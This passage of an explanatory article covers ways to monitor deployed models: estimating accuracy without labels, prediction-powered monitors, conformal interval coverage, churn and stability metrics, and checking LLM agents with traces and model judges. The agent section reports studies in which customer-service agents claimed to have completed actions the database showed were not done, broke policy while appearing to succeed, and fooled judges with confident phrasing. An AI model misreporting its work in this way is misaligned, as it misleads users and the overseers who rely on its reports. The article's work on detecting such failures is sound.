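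They then estimated the model's F1 score with importance weighting and with optimal transport. Optimal transport matches current cases with old ones so that the total distance between their inputs is as small as possible, then gives each current case the outcome of its matched old case. It assumes that the recorded inputs have changed but the outcomes have not. The table shows the average error over 30 random draws.

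| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate only when its assumption about the cause was right. When the two changes happened together, both methods did worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that 10 per cent of users have no recorded activity and 60 per cent of them leave, compared with 10 per cent of the others. Overall, 15 per cent leave. A month later, 55 per cent have no recorded activity. If the additional users have stopped listening, 0.55 × 60 + 0.45 × 10 = 37.5 per cent of all users will leave, as importance weighting predicts. If a failed join has erased half the activity records, still only 15 per cent will leave, as optimal transport predicts. The activity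 figures are the same in both cases, so the service can't choose between the estimates without knowing the cause.

Leest and colleagues obtain this knowledge from the pipeline's own records, such as a flag that shows whether a join succeeded for each user, or the age of the data behind an input. Their method recreates current conditions on old cases with known outcomes:

1. Reproduce the fault. If the join with the user profiles now fails for 30 per cent of users, blank the profiles of a random 30 per cent of old users and fill the gaps as the live software would.
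2. Weight the old users to match the current population, using only inputs that the fault has not affected.
3. Run the model on these altered and weighted cases, and compare its predictions with the known outcomes.

They worked out the first step for six common faults: a missing field, a failed join, an out-of-date snapshot, a delayed stream of events, a changed conversion table, and a software update that reaches only some cases. They then added simulated faults to real data from 12 benchmark datasets, the streaming service, a set of taxi-style trip durations and the lender LendingClub. For faults that made data go missing, these were the average errors in the estimated F1 score, in percentage points:

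| Method | Benchmark datasets | Streaming service | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming no change | 4.8 | 11.2 | 2.9 |
| Importance weighting | 4.0 | 9.9 | 3.5 |
| Optimal transport | 12.2 | 15.7 | 4.2 |
| Recreating the fault and weighting | 2.6 | 6.8 | 3.4 |

The combined method was usually the best, but on the loans, assuming no change gave the smallest error for F1. For the accuracy of the same loan models, the combined method was off by 1.5 points, compared with 1.8 for importance weighting and 6.7 for assuming no change.

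The service can also run the test with and without a given fault to estimate how much a repair would improve the model. In a simulated 12-week period with five faults, the profile join failed for many users in week 6, but repairing it would have helped little. Correcting the table of payment types would have helped the most. In week 12, replacing out-of-date activity data would have lowered the F1 score because the model would have missed more of the users who left.

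Concept drift may still go unnoticed. In week 8 of the same simulation, the share of users leaving nearly doubled from the week before and the model's performance dropped sharply, even without the simulated faults. The estimate did not reflect the drop. Leest and colleagues did not establish the cause.

Most of their tests also gave the method a complete and correct list of faults. When they introduced four faults at once and listed only some of them, the estimates got worse. But as long as they listed at least one, the method's average error was lower than that of importance weighting for every dataset and metric. They did not test what happens if an engineer identifies the wrong fault, and none of the faults came from a real incident.

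### Adding a small labelled sample

A few true outcomes from the current period make these assumptions unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues' prediction-powered monitor combines these outcomes with easily obtained labels from a second model, which could be a larger version of the deployed model or a model judge.

Suppose clerks check a random 500 of the salary model's 10,000 decisions, and a second model examines all of them. The second model disagrees with 8 per cent of the 9,500 unchecked decisions. Among the 500 checked ones it disagrees with 9 per cent, while the clerks find that 12 per cent are wrong. The second model has therefore understated the error rate by three points where the lender can check it, and the lender corrects for this:

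estimated error rate = 8 + (12 − 9) = 11 per cent

The second model's mistakes affect the 8 and the 9 equally, so on average they cancel out. The estimate is therefore unbiased however poor the second model is, but a good one makes it more precise. If the second model's verdict differs from the clerks' on 25 of the 500 decisions, the standard error is about 1.0 percentage point, compared with 1.5 for the clerks' checks alone. The lender would need about 1,000 checks to get the same precision without the second model.

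A poor second model can add noise, so Zhang and colleagues multiply its two error rates by a factor, η. If η is 0, the estimate depends only on the clerks' labels. They set η using data from the previous 60 time steps and raise it when the second model's verdicts closely follow the true ones. Because η depends only on earlier data, adjusting it does not bias the estimate. In tests with an inaccurate second model, this method took about as long to raise an alarm as one that used only true labels, while a version with a fixed η could take longer.

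Zhang and colleagues feed these estimates into Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk monitor and keep its guaranteed limit on false alarms. The guarantee holds for any kind of shift, including concept drift, and for any second model, if the checked cases are a random sample of current ones.

In experiments, the prediction-powered monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step, so an earlier alarm also meant fewer labels. With increasingly noisy images, it needed about 40 fewer labels than the 800 the standard monitor needed, a reduction of 5 per cent. An alternative that used no labels from the current period never raised an alarm. Even when the image classifier supplied its own labels, the prediction-powered monitor needed about 30 fewer true labels than the standard one.

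The prediction-powered monitor needed fewer labels when its second model was better. In the language-model test, the standard monitor needed about 530 labels, while the prediction-powered one needed 509 with the weakest second model and 450, about 15 per cent fewer than the standard monitor, with the strongest, GPT-4.1. With GPT-4.1, the delay after the average loss passed the limit fell by about a third, from 250 steps to 170.

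*Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) describes a refinement of prediction-powered methods that needed over 24 per cent fewer labels than the standard methods to get an equally precise result on American census data. That test estimated how wages vary with age rather than how well a model was performing, so the reduction might not carry over to monitoring.

This helps the lender only where someone can establish the true outcome quickly, as the clerks can for the salary model. For the loan model, the lender has to rely on estimates such as PAPE's until the outcomes arrive. It should store those estimates so it can later check how far off they were and whether it was reasonable to assume that P(Y|X) had not changed.

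## What coverage and stability metrics measure

Dashboards often show coverage and stability next to estimates of accuracy, but a model can have high coverage and stability and still give wrong answers. "Coverage" also has at least three meanings, so two teams that each report 90 per cent coverage may have measured different things.

| Metric | Formula | What a high value can hide |
|---|---|---|
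| Monitoring coverage | Cases observed / all cases | Nobody knows whether the predictions were right |
| Interval coverage | True outcomes inside the stated interval / all true outcomes | The intervals are uselessly wide, or fail for one group |
| Answer rate | Cases answered / all cases | The answers are wrong |

### Monitoring coverage

The lender can observe all of its traffic and still know nothing about some of its decisions. These are its figures for one week:

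| What the lender counts | Observed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with a logged score | 10,000 of 10,000 | 100% |
| Applications with an outcome today | 0 of 10,000 | 0% |
| Applications with an outcome after a year | 6,000 of 10,000 | 60% |
| Rejected applications with an outcome, ever | 0 of 4,000 | 0% |

The 60 per cent figure is an average across all applicants. Suppose 2,000 of them have short credit histories and the lender approves 400 of these, while it approves 5,600 of the other 8,000. Outcome coverage is then 20 per cent for the first group and 70 per cent for the second, so the lender will have less outcome data on the group its model rejects more often.

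The 100 per cent figure can also be wrong. If logging fails on one of the lender's ten servers, 1,000 applications disappear from both the top and the bottom of the fraction, and the dashboard shows 9,000 out of 9,000. To notice this, the lender needs a separate count, such as the number of application forms submitted. The problem is probably worse for models that run on phones or other devices, which may lose their connection. Only one of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed covers monitoring on such devices.

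### Interval coverage

Some models give a range instead of a single number. Suppose one of the lender's models estimates monthly income from bank transactions, and clerks later establish the true figure from payslips. The lender wants ranges that contain the true income 90 per cent of the time. Conformal prediction produces them from past errors:

1. Take 999 past cases that the model did not learn from and whose true incomes are known.
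2. Calculate the size of the model's error in each case.
3. Sort the errors and take the 900th smallest, say 400.
4. Give each new applicant a range of the estimate plus or minus 400.

If the new applicant is exchangeable with the old ones, every ordering of the 1,000 cases is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 900 in 1,000 chance of being no larger than 400. This holds for any model, though a bad model gets wider ranges.

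The 90 per cent is an average over all applicants. Suppose 5 per cent of them are self-employed and their ranges contain the true income only half the time, while everyone else's do 92 per cent of the time. Overall coverage is 0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 92 = 89.9 per cent, which looks on target. If clerks check 500 random cases and split them by type of employment, they will find about 12 misses among some 25 self-employed applicants, rather than the two or three expected at 90 per cent coverage. The lender can then calculate a separate margin for the self-employed from past errors in predicting their income.

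Drift breaks the guarantee because new cases are no longer exchangeable with old ones. If applicants' incomes become harder to predict, a margin of 400 is too small. *SteelAgent* (2026) describes a system that predicts the strength of steel with nominal 90 per cent intervals. On data from a held-out source, the intervals covered about 38 per cent of outcomes, a shortfall of 52.4 percentage points. *SteelAgent* warns that a wide interval offers little assurance about a new source. It recommends tracking coverage as measured outcomes arrive, although the kind of shift can't be determined from a shortfall alone.

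### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed correcting the intervals after each outcome. The lender starts with a permitted miss rate of 10 per cent and updates it as follows:

new rate = old rate + γ × (0.10 − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the true income fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers the permitted rate by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.05 points, which narrows the range. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the rate settles only when about one case in ten is a miss.

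The long-run average miss rate approaches the target however the data change. If the permitted rate falls below zero, which takes 23 misses in a row from the starting point, the method outputs a range containing every possible income, so the misses have to stop. With these settings, the average miss rate after T cases is guaranteed to be within 181/T of the target. This bound is 36 percentage points after 500 cases, ten after 1,810 and one after 18,100.

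In practice the adaptive method can do much better than its guarantee. Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of share prices and measured coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the ordinary method failed badly during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed near 90 per cent, varying about as much as it would by chance. They chose the four stocks they plotted because the ordinary method had clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method also did well on the other eight they examined.

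The coverage chart can stay near 90 per cent while the model gets worse, because adaptive intervals widen to cover its larger errors. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) shows this with predictions of AI agents' evaluation scores. After a release of the coding tool Windsurf, the adaptive intervals widened by 35 per cent within six hours and took 48 hours to settle, while fixed-width intervals lost coverage. In stable periods, the adaptive intervals were 8 per cent wider than ordinary conformal ones.

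The lender should therefore plot width next to coverage. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) calculates both over a moving window of 250 cases. One of its simulations applied adaptive conformal inference to four prediction models with a target of 90 per cent coverage. The model that came closest to the target, at 91.4 per cent, had the widest and therefore least informative intervals of the four, with an average width of 6.3. Another model covered 95.8 per cent with an average width of only 3.9.

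Coverage can also be too close to its target. Correct 90 per cent intervals would miss about 100,000 times in a million independent cases, and chance alone would typically move that total by about 300. Adaptive conformal inference with the settings above keeps the total within 181 of 100,000. It does this by widening intervals after bad luck and narrowing them after good luck, even if nothing has changed. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows when this distortion is unavoidable. A method that must bring average coverage towards its target faster than 1/√T has to depart from correct intervals on stable data more than ordinary conformal prediction does. Under a looser requirement, the departure need not be larger by more than a constant factor. The paper's method uses ordinary conformal intervals and overrides them only when coverage is about to breach the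 long-run limit.

Late outcomes weaken the correction further. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show that if each outcome arrives τ cases late, the method behaves like τ separate sequences that alternate, each updated from only one case in τ. Suppose the lender predicted how much each borrower would repay in twelve months. Each sequence would get one update a year, so with the settings above, the method would guarantee coverage within ten points of the target only after 1,810 years. The intervals might be good much sooner, but the guarantee does not ensure that. According to El Halabi and Brandt, performance depends on the ratio of the delay to how long past errors remain informative. In their simulations, this ratio explained performance well for one common pattern of errors and less well for others.

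### Answer rate

A model that is unsure can abstain or pass a case to a person. Research on abstention often calls the share of cases it does answer "coverage" too. Suppose the lender's salary model becomes more cautious:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer rate | 95% | 80% |
| Accuracy on answered cases | 90% | 93% |
| Correct answers, share of all cases | 85.5% | 74.4% |
| Wrong answers, share of all cases | 9.5% | 5.6% |
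| Cases passed to clerks | 5% | 20% |

A dashboard that plots only accuracy on answered cases shows a three-point improvement, but per 10,000 cases the model now gives 1,110 fewer correct answers and only 390 fewer wrong ones. If the model hasn't otherwise changed, 74 per cent of the answers it newly withholds would have been correct.

If an abstention counts as zero and a correct answer as one, the cautious version is better only when a wrong answer does at least 2.85 times as much harm as a correct one does good (1,110/390). The lender also needs clerks to handle another 1,500 cases a week, which takes 125 hours at five minutes each.

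*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) addresses this trade-off by setting the threshold for abstaining according to how many originally correct answers the model would lose on held-out images. The lender's model loses 13 per cent of its correct answers (11.1/85.5), and the lender could have set a limit beforehand of, say, 5 per cent.

A fall in the answer rate at a fixed threshold is a useful warning because the lender can measure it without knowing the true outcomes. A steady rate is weaker evidence that the model is still working well, because an overconfident model will keep answering unfamiliar cases. Two versions of a model can also each answer 80 per cent of cases without answering the same ones.

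### Coverage of tests

Software engineers use coverage differently, to mean the share of a program's code that their tests run. Neuron coverage applies this idea to neural networks. Its simplest form is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. An organisation might hope that a test set with high neuron coverage will expose most of a model's faults before release, or that live inputs will indicate a problem when they activate neurons that no test input activated.

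Evidence from language models suggests that coverage is a poor guide to errors. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined seven coverage measures on five models, including BERT and Llama 2. Adding examples altered to make the model fail to a test set raised coverage by only 0.32 per cent more than adding examples altered with random noise. Nearly all of the increase came from adding new inputs, whether or not they caused errors. With a low threshold, the original test set had already activated every neuron in BERT, so the simplest measure could not rise any further.

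Neuron coverage did better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared varied test sets with sets made by slightly rewording a few examples, and coverage ranked them correctly in 26 of 33 configurations. In 30 of the 33, it also reflected how evenly the sets represented different categories. Using coverage to guide test generation produced slightly more inputs that caused model errors (4.56 per cent more according to the abstract, 3.35 per cent according to the introduction). The models tested are small and old by current standards, and calculating coverage takes more computation on larger ones.

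More sophisticated measures also have problems. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, criticise a leading measure based on the variance of neurons' outputs. If a neuron outputs +10 on one test and −10 on another, the variance is 100. Adding tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set includes the original two. The measure's designers avoided this by ignoring tests that reduce the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. In the paper's experiments, reordering them lowered the score by up to 10.42 per cent. The score also has no maximum, so testers can't tell when they have done enough.

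Coverage of the inputs themselves looks more promising. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier method that compresses inputs into a few underlying features and counts how many combinations of them the tests include. They report that this count correlates strongly with finding faults. Test-set size could explain part of the correlation, since larger test sets tend to include more combinations and find more faults. The lender can do something similar without a neural network. With four regions, three types of employment and two lengths of credit history, there are 24 kinds of applicant. If the test set has enough known outcomes for only 18 of them, test-input coverage is 75 per cent, and the lender knows which six kinds need more data.

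### Flips between versions

Stability metrics measure how much a model's behaviour changes. Prediction churn is the share of cases on which two versions disagree:

churn = cases with different predictions / all cases

*Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets* (2026) notes that churn can occur even when the versions have similar overall accuracy. Once the lender knows the true outcomes, it can divide the changes into positive flips, from wrong to right, and negative flips, from right to wrong. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes positive flips as the desirable result of an update and negative flips as a possible source of unexpected behaviour.

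Averages conceal many such flips. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of openly available language models. These are their results for the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3:

| Benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | Right before | Of these, wrong after | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 | 29.3% |
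| GPQA (advanced science) | +4.5 | 147 | 61 | 41.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 | 1,196 | 31 | 2.6% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | +7.5 | 3,437 | 180 | 5.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | +1.2 | 125 | 15 | 12.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | +2.8 | 296 | 40 | 13.5% |

The new model was more accurate on every benchmark, but on each one it also got some questions wrong that the old model had got right. On the 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions, accuracy rose by 2.1 points, a net gain of 63 correct answers. About 428 answers changed from wrong to right (positive flips) and 365 from right to wrong (negative flips). The old model had probably guessed some of the negative flips correctly by luck, since both models answered without written reasoning and the old one got only 42 per cent right. The models had seven or eight billion parameters, and larger ones might flip less often.

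Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest tenth of cases back to the old model. This clearly improved overall accuracy in only one of three trials, by 1.8 points. In the other two, it lost about as many correct answers from the new model as it recovered from the old one, or more.

Churn alone can't separate a repair from a fault. Suppose the salary model gets 10 per cent of its yes-or-no decisions wrong. A new version that corrects every mistake has a churn of 10 per cent, and so does one that corrects nothing and gets another 10 per cent wrong. A version with no churn keeps all the old mistakes. If the lender also knows the change in accuracy, it can work out the negative flips for yes-or-no answers:

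negative flips = (churn − gain in accuracy) / 2

With a churn of 10 per cent and an accuracy gain of 6 percentage points, 2 per cent of decisions went from right to wrong and 8 per cent from wrong to right.

Some churn appears even when the design stays the same, because retraining on a slightly different sample of the same data also changes predictions. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) recommends training a second model on resampled data and noting where it disagrees with the first. On all eight chemistry datasets tested, these disagreements predicted which results would flip after retraining better than a single model's uncertainty did. The lender could set a baseline the same way. If two copies of the current design disagree on 4 per cent of applicants, 5 per cent churn in a new release is unremarkable.

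### Rankings and attributions

For a model that outputs scores, the lender can also compare how two versions rank applicants. Kendall's tau, a common measure of rank agreement, looks at every pair of applicants:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose four applicants have estimated risks of 2, 4, 9 and 11 per cent, and the lender approves anyone below 10 per cent. If a new version doubles every estimate, the order stays the same and tau is 1, but the lender now approves two applicants instead of three. If another version swaps the two safest applicants, tau falls to (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67 and no decision changes. Rank agreement is most useful to a lender that approves a fixed share of applicants, and even then only changes in order across the cut-off affect who gets a loan.

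Attribution methods divide a prediction among the inputs, for instance by estimating how much each one raised or lowered the score. Naveed and colleagues define feature-attribution drift as a change in which inputs drive the predictions, relative to a training baseline. Suppose income accounts for 40 per cent of the total attribution, debt for 35 and credit history for 25, and the shares later become 20, 35 and 45. Half the sum of the absolute changes is 20 points, the amount of attribution that has moved from income to credit history.

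A change in attributions can help an engineer find the input behind a shift in the scores, but it doesn't measure harm. If the lender records both monthly and annual income, a retrained model may rely on one instead of the other, which changes the attributions but not the predictions. Attributions can also stay the same when the model gets worse. They depend only on the model and its inputs, so if neither changes, concept drift doesn't affect them.

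### Agreement across repeated runs

A language model may answer the same question differently each time. *LLM4Trust* (2026) measures this with an inconsistency rate, the share of inputs for which repeated runs don't all give the same output. The rate rises with the number of runs, so rates based on different numbers of runs are not comparable. If a model gives one answer 95 per cent of the time and another 5 per cent of the time, two runs will differ in 9.5 per cent of cases, while five runs will include a disagreement in 23 per cent.

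Stability metrics also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether a small Llama model refused requests. A single run agreed with the verdict from five runs 98.7 per cent of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3 per cent at temperature 1. *LLM4Trust* also found that lower temperatures made answers more consistent, but found no clear relation between temperature and accuracy. The lender could therefore make its payslip reader look more stable by lowering the temperature, without making it read payslips any better.

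A model can be perfectly stable and still be wrong. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave three language models a table of genetic test results and asked them to pick the 20 most important genes from a borderline group. The right answer followed from the numbers in the table. Riasat ran each model ten times and measured the overlap between lists as the number of genes on both divided by the number on at least one. Each model chose the same genes in every run, an overlap of 1.00. Overlap with the correct list was 1.00 for Gemini 3, 0.14 for GPT-5.2 and 0.00 for Claude Opus 4.5. For two lists of 20, an overlap of 0.14 means sharing five genes.

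In another test, Riasat changed the wording of the request, and the overlap between Gemini's two lists was only 0.08. Some of that difference may be legitimate, because one wording emphasised statistical significance and the other the size of the effect. The study used a single table, so it can't show how common such failures are. Still, a monitor that tracked only repeated-run agreement would have given all three models a perfect score.

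The same problem affects agents. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each of a set of tasks and scored the consistency of each task's outcome as:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If an update takes an agent from never completing a task to completing it in three runs out of five, its consistency score falls from 1 to 0.04.

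Rabanser and colleagues found that outcome consistency remained low, even among models released in 2026, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, which makes their results vary more from run to run. A lender that chose its agent by this score alone could pick one that consistently fails, because repeated failure also counts as consistent.

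## Monitoring language models and agents

Suppose the lender adds a language-model assistant that answers borrowers' questions in 10,000 conversations a week and can refund a late fee or move a payment date. Engineers call such a model an agent because it acts through other programs, or tools. They can compare the loan model's estimate with what the borrower eventually did, but the assistant's replies have no true outcome to compare them with. A question about a double charge has many acceptable answers, and someone has to decide whether the borrower received one of them.

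The assistant can also answer the same question differently on different days, which Rao and colleagues give as one reason that tests before release are not enough. Its reply can also look correct when it has acted wrongly. If the assistant refunds the right amount without checking that the borrower is eligible, the borrower gets the same message as after a proper refund. Naveed and colleagues list endless loops, needless tool calls, half-finished tasks and unsafe shortcuts among the faults that may not show in the final reply.

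### Fixed test prompts

When outcomes are missing, the simplest signal is the assistant's accuracy on questions whose answers the lender already knows. The lender might write 200 questions about invented accounts and send them to the assistant every day, using the same servers and settings that handle real borrowers' questions. Because the test questions stay the same, a drop from the usual 180 correct answers to 150 means that something in the system has changed.

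The lender has to send the 200 questions to its live servers because a separate test copy may not share their faults. If one of its ten servers is misconfigured, the kind of fault that affected Anthropic in 2025, only about 20 of the questions will reach that server. The fault may then show up only when the lender splits the score by server, as with approval rates. The lender should also run the questions many times while the assistant is working well, to learn how much the score varies by chance.

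Fixed prompts don't test how the assistant handles questions that borrowers have only recently started asking. They also stop being a fair test if engineers tune the assistant on them.

### Signals from real conversations

User feedback covers real questions but comes from a biased sample. Suppose 500 of 10,000 borrowers are dissatisfied, and 15 per cent of them leave a rating, compared with 3 per cent of the others. The dashboard will show 75 bad ratings and 285 good ones, so 21 per cent are bad. If a more prominent button then doubles the number of good ratings but not bad ones, the figure falls to 12 per cent, although the assistant is no better. Users may also reward the wrong qualities, such as flattery, which led OpenAI to withdraw a ChatGPT update in 2025. And a borrower who believes a false promise of a refund has no reason to complain until the money fails to arrive.

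An embedding is a list of numbers that a model calculates from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026), a report on a webinar about running agents, names semantic and embedding drift as a source of significant errors. The lender can compare this week's embeddings with the baseline using MMD or a classifier two-sample test. This comparison is good at showing that borrowers are asking about something new, but much worse at finding wrong answers, because "you owe 1,200" and "you owe 12,000" get similar embeddings. The lender must also keep the embedding model fixed, or recalculate the baseline when it changes.

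Embeddings can show that conversations have changed without showing what they are now about. Anthropic built a system called Clio to summarise the use of its Claude models without having staff read individual chats. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, describes the main steps:

1. A language model extracts a short description of each chat, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details.
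2. The system groups similar descriptions into clusters.
3. It discards clusters with few chats or users, for example those with fewer than 50 chats, and summarises the rest.
4. Another model grades each summary's privacy from 1 to 5, where 1 means that it contains direct identifiers such as names.

At the lender, a system like this might show that the cluster about double charges has grown from 60 conversations a week to 400, a topic nobody had thought to plot. It would not show a fault that affected 30 borrowers, because the third step would remove them. Anthropic's paper *Clio* (2024) warns that personal information could get through several safeguards if their failures are correlated, and that a summary could reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying any individual. Anthropic therefore audits the safeguards regularly.

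### Checking each step

A trace records every tool call an agent made in one conversation, with its arguments and result. With traces, the lender can check the agent's steps as well as its reply, and can check many of those steps with ordinary code.

The most useful check compares what the agent said with what is in the database. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by agents from eight model families, which failed in 1,730 of them. In 45 per cent of the airline failures and 47 per cent of the retail ones, the agent told the customer it had completed an action when the database showed otherwise. The figure was 3 per cent in a telecoms setting where the simulated customer could also check and change things. If the lender's assistant reports a refund, a few lines of code can check the database for it.

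An agent can also reach the right final state in the wrong way. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) checked whether agents accurately reported what they had read and done, followed company policy in both words and actions, respected the user's wishes and answered every question. Between 27 and 78 per cent of the runs that a benchmark had counted as successes failed at least one of these checks. GPT-5 did most of the grading, so these percentages include its mistakes.

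Fixed rules avoid that problem but catch only the faults someone has anticipated. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk and inserted single faults into 100 correct runs to make 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six fault types. A checker with eight rules caught every fault of four types, including refunds without an eligibility check, and raised no false alarms. It missed every fault of the other two types, in which the agent fetched the order again instead of the policy or added an invented promise to the reply. Another rule, which required tools to be used in a set order, caught the repeated fetches. But it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original rules had passed, since a real agent may have good reasons to vary the order.

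Traces may include the model's written reasoning, but as Mohammadi notes, this may not show how the model reached its answer.

### What a judge's flag rate means

Many organisations use a model judge to assess whether replies were clear, relevant or misleading, because no rule can determine this. The judge reads each conversation and flags those it classifies as faulty. The dashboard then plots the share of conversations flagged, which differs from the share that are actually faulty.

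Let r be the true failure rate, s the judge's sensitivity (the share of faulty conversations it flags) and c its specificity (the share of sound ones it passes). Flags come from faulty conversations that the judge catches and sound ones that it wrongly flags:

flag rate = r × s + (1 − r) × (1 − c)

Solving for r gives the correction:

r = (flag rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. If the lender's judge has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, it would flag 5 per cent of conversations even if the assistant never failed. If it flags 7 per cent, the true failure rate is (0.07 − 0.05)/0.75, or about 2.7 per cent.

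| True failure rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flag rate on the dashboard | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 80% | 95% | 7.0% | 30% |
| 2.7% | 80% | 93% | 8.9% | 24% |
| 5.3% | 80% | 95% | 8.9% | 47% |
| 1.0% | 80% | 95% | 5.8% | 14% |

The dashboard shows 8.9 per cent whether the judge's specificity alone falls by two points (second row) or the assistant alone starts failing twice as often (third row). Using the old specificity of 95 per cent, the correction gives a failure rate of 5.3 per cent in both cases, so it doesn't help unless the lender notices that specificity has fallen. Flags are also less reliable when failures are rare. At a true failure rate of 1 per cent (last row), six out of seven flags are wrong.

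### How accurate judges are

Many studies of language-model judges report only how often the judges agree with people. *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models uphold research integrity, had three people grade 997 responses. GPT-5.5 matched their majority verdict in 90.8 per cent of cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 91.5 per cent of the 973 cases where it returned a valid verdict. Agreement was lowest for prompts with hidden intent, where the people also agreed least with one another.

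The agreement rate alone isn't enough to make the correction. At a failure rate of 2.7 per cent, a judge that never flags anything agrees with people 97.3 per cent of the time. *CI-Work* (2026) tests whether office agents disclose information they should withhold. Its judge agreed with people in 88 per cent of cases about whether an agent had used a piece of information. In 38 of the 43 disagreements, the judge missed information that people found the agent had used. A monitor built on that judge would tend to understate how often agents disclose information they should withhold.

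A judge's measured sensitivity can also be misleading. Four of Mohammadi's six fault types left the final reply unchanged, so a judge given only the request and the reply could not detect them. It still flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of those faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the original, correct runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the flag rate on the matching clean runs from the flag rate on the faulty ones, which here gives zero.

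When Mohammadi gave the same model the full trace and told it to check each step, it caught all 200 of these faults and flagged none of the 100 clean runs. When it saw every step but had to judge only the reply, the gap between its flag rates for faulty and clean runs fell from 100 to 69 percentage points, so the instructions matter as well as the evidence. The step-checking judge was still poor at finding faults in the reply itself, flagging one of four invented promises every time but the other three only once in 42 attempts. A smaller model given the same step-checking instructions flagged all the clean runs.

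A hundred clean runs are also too few to measure a low false-alarm rate with confidence. The true rate could be as high as 3.6 per cent. At that rate, if 5 per cent of live runs were faulty, only 55 per cent of flags would be correct.

Advani got much worse results from judges that could read the whole conversation. He tested five models as judges with several kinds of instructions, and none had an AUC above 0.65 for telling false claims of success from real successes, even when given the full task specification. The judges gave much higher completion scores to conversations that contained confident phrases such as "successfully processed", whether or not the action had worked. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUC of 0.83 on tasks it had not been trained on. On a second benchmark, where agents wrote code to operate everyday apps, the best judge reached 0.54 and the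 classifier 0.95.

The difference is probably due in part to the kinds of fault the judges had to detect. Mohammadi's judge checked whether a scripted run broke a written procedure, while Advani's judges assessed whether a long series of actions had achieved what the customer wanted. Advani's judges also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better. The classifier needs labelled failures from the same kind of work, which a lender with a new assistant won't have.

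### Calibrating a judge against people

To use the correction, the lender needs human grades for some conversations that the judge has also graded, including ones it did not flag. Few grades mean an imprecise result. By the formula of Lee and colleagues, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately:

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + r² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

Here f is the flag rate, n the number of conversations the judge has graded, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of sound and faulty conversations that people have graded. The middle term dominates when failures are rare, because a small error in the specificity then affects nearly every conversation. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for allocating human grading, about 430 of 500 graded conversations would be sound ones. The lender's estimate would then be 2.7 per cent, plus or minus 2.8 percentage points.

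That margin is wider than the 1.4 points the lender would get by ignoring the judge and having people grade 500 conversations chosen at random. Lee and colleagues calculate that, with plenty of grades and a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 95 per cent, the corrected estimate is more precise than human grading alone only if the failure rate is between about 6 and 94 per cent. If both are 90 per cent, the range narrows to between 17 and 83 per cent. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, improved on human grading alone, but GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

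The prediction-powered method of Zhang and colleagues avoids this loss because it can give less weight to a poor judge, but it needs new human grades from the current period. Reusing old grades can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose 20 per cent of the conversations in the lender's calibration set are faulty. The judge misses faulty conversations amounting to 4 per cent of the set and wrongly flags sound ones amounting to another 4 per cent, so it flags 20 per cent, the same as the true rate. A method that corrects by the difference between these two rates would leave this week's estimate at 7 per cent. The Rogan–Gladen formula would still give 2.7 per cent if the judge's sensitivity and specificity had not changed.

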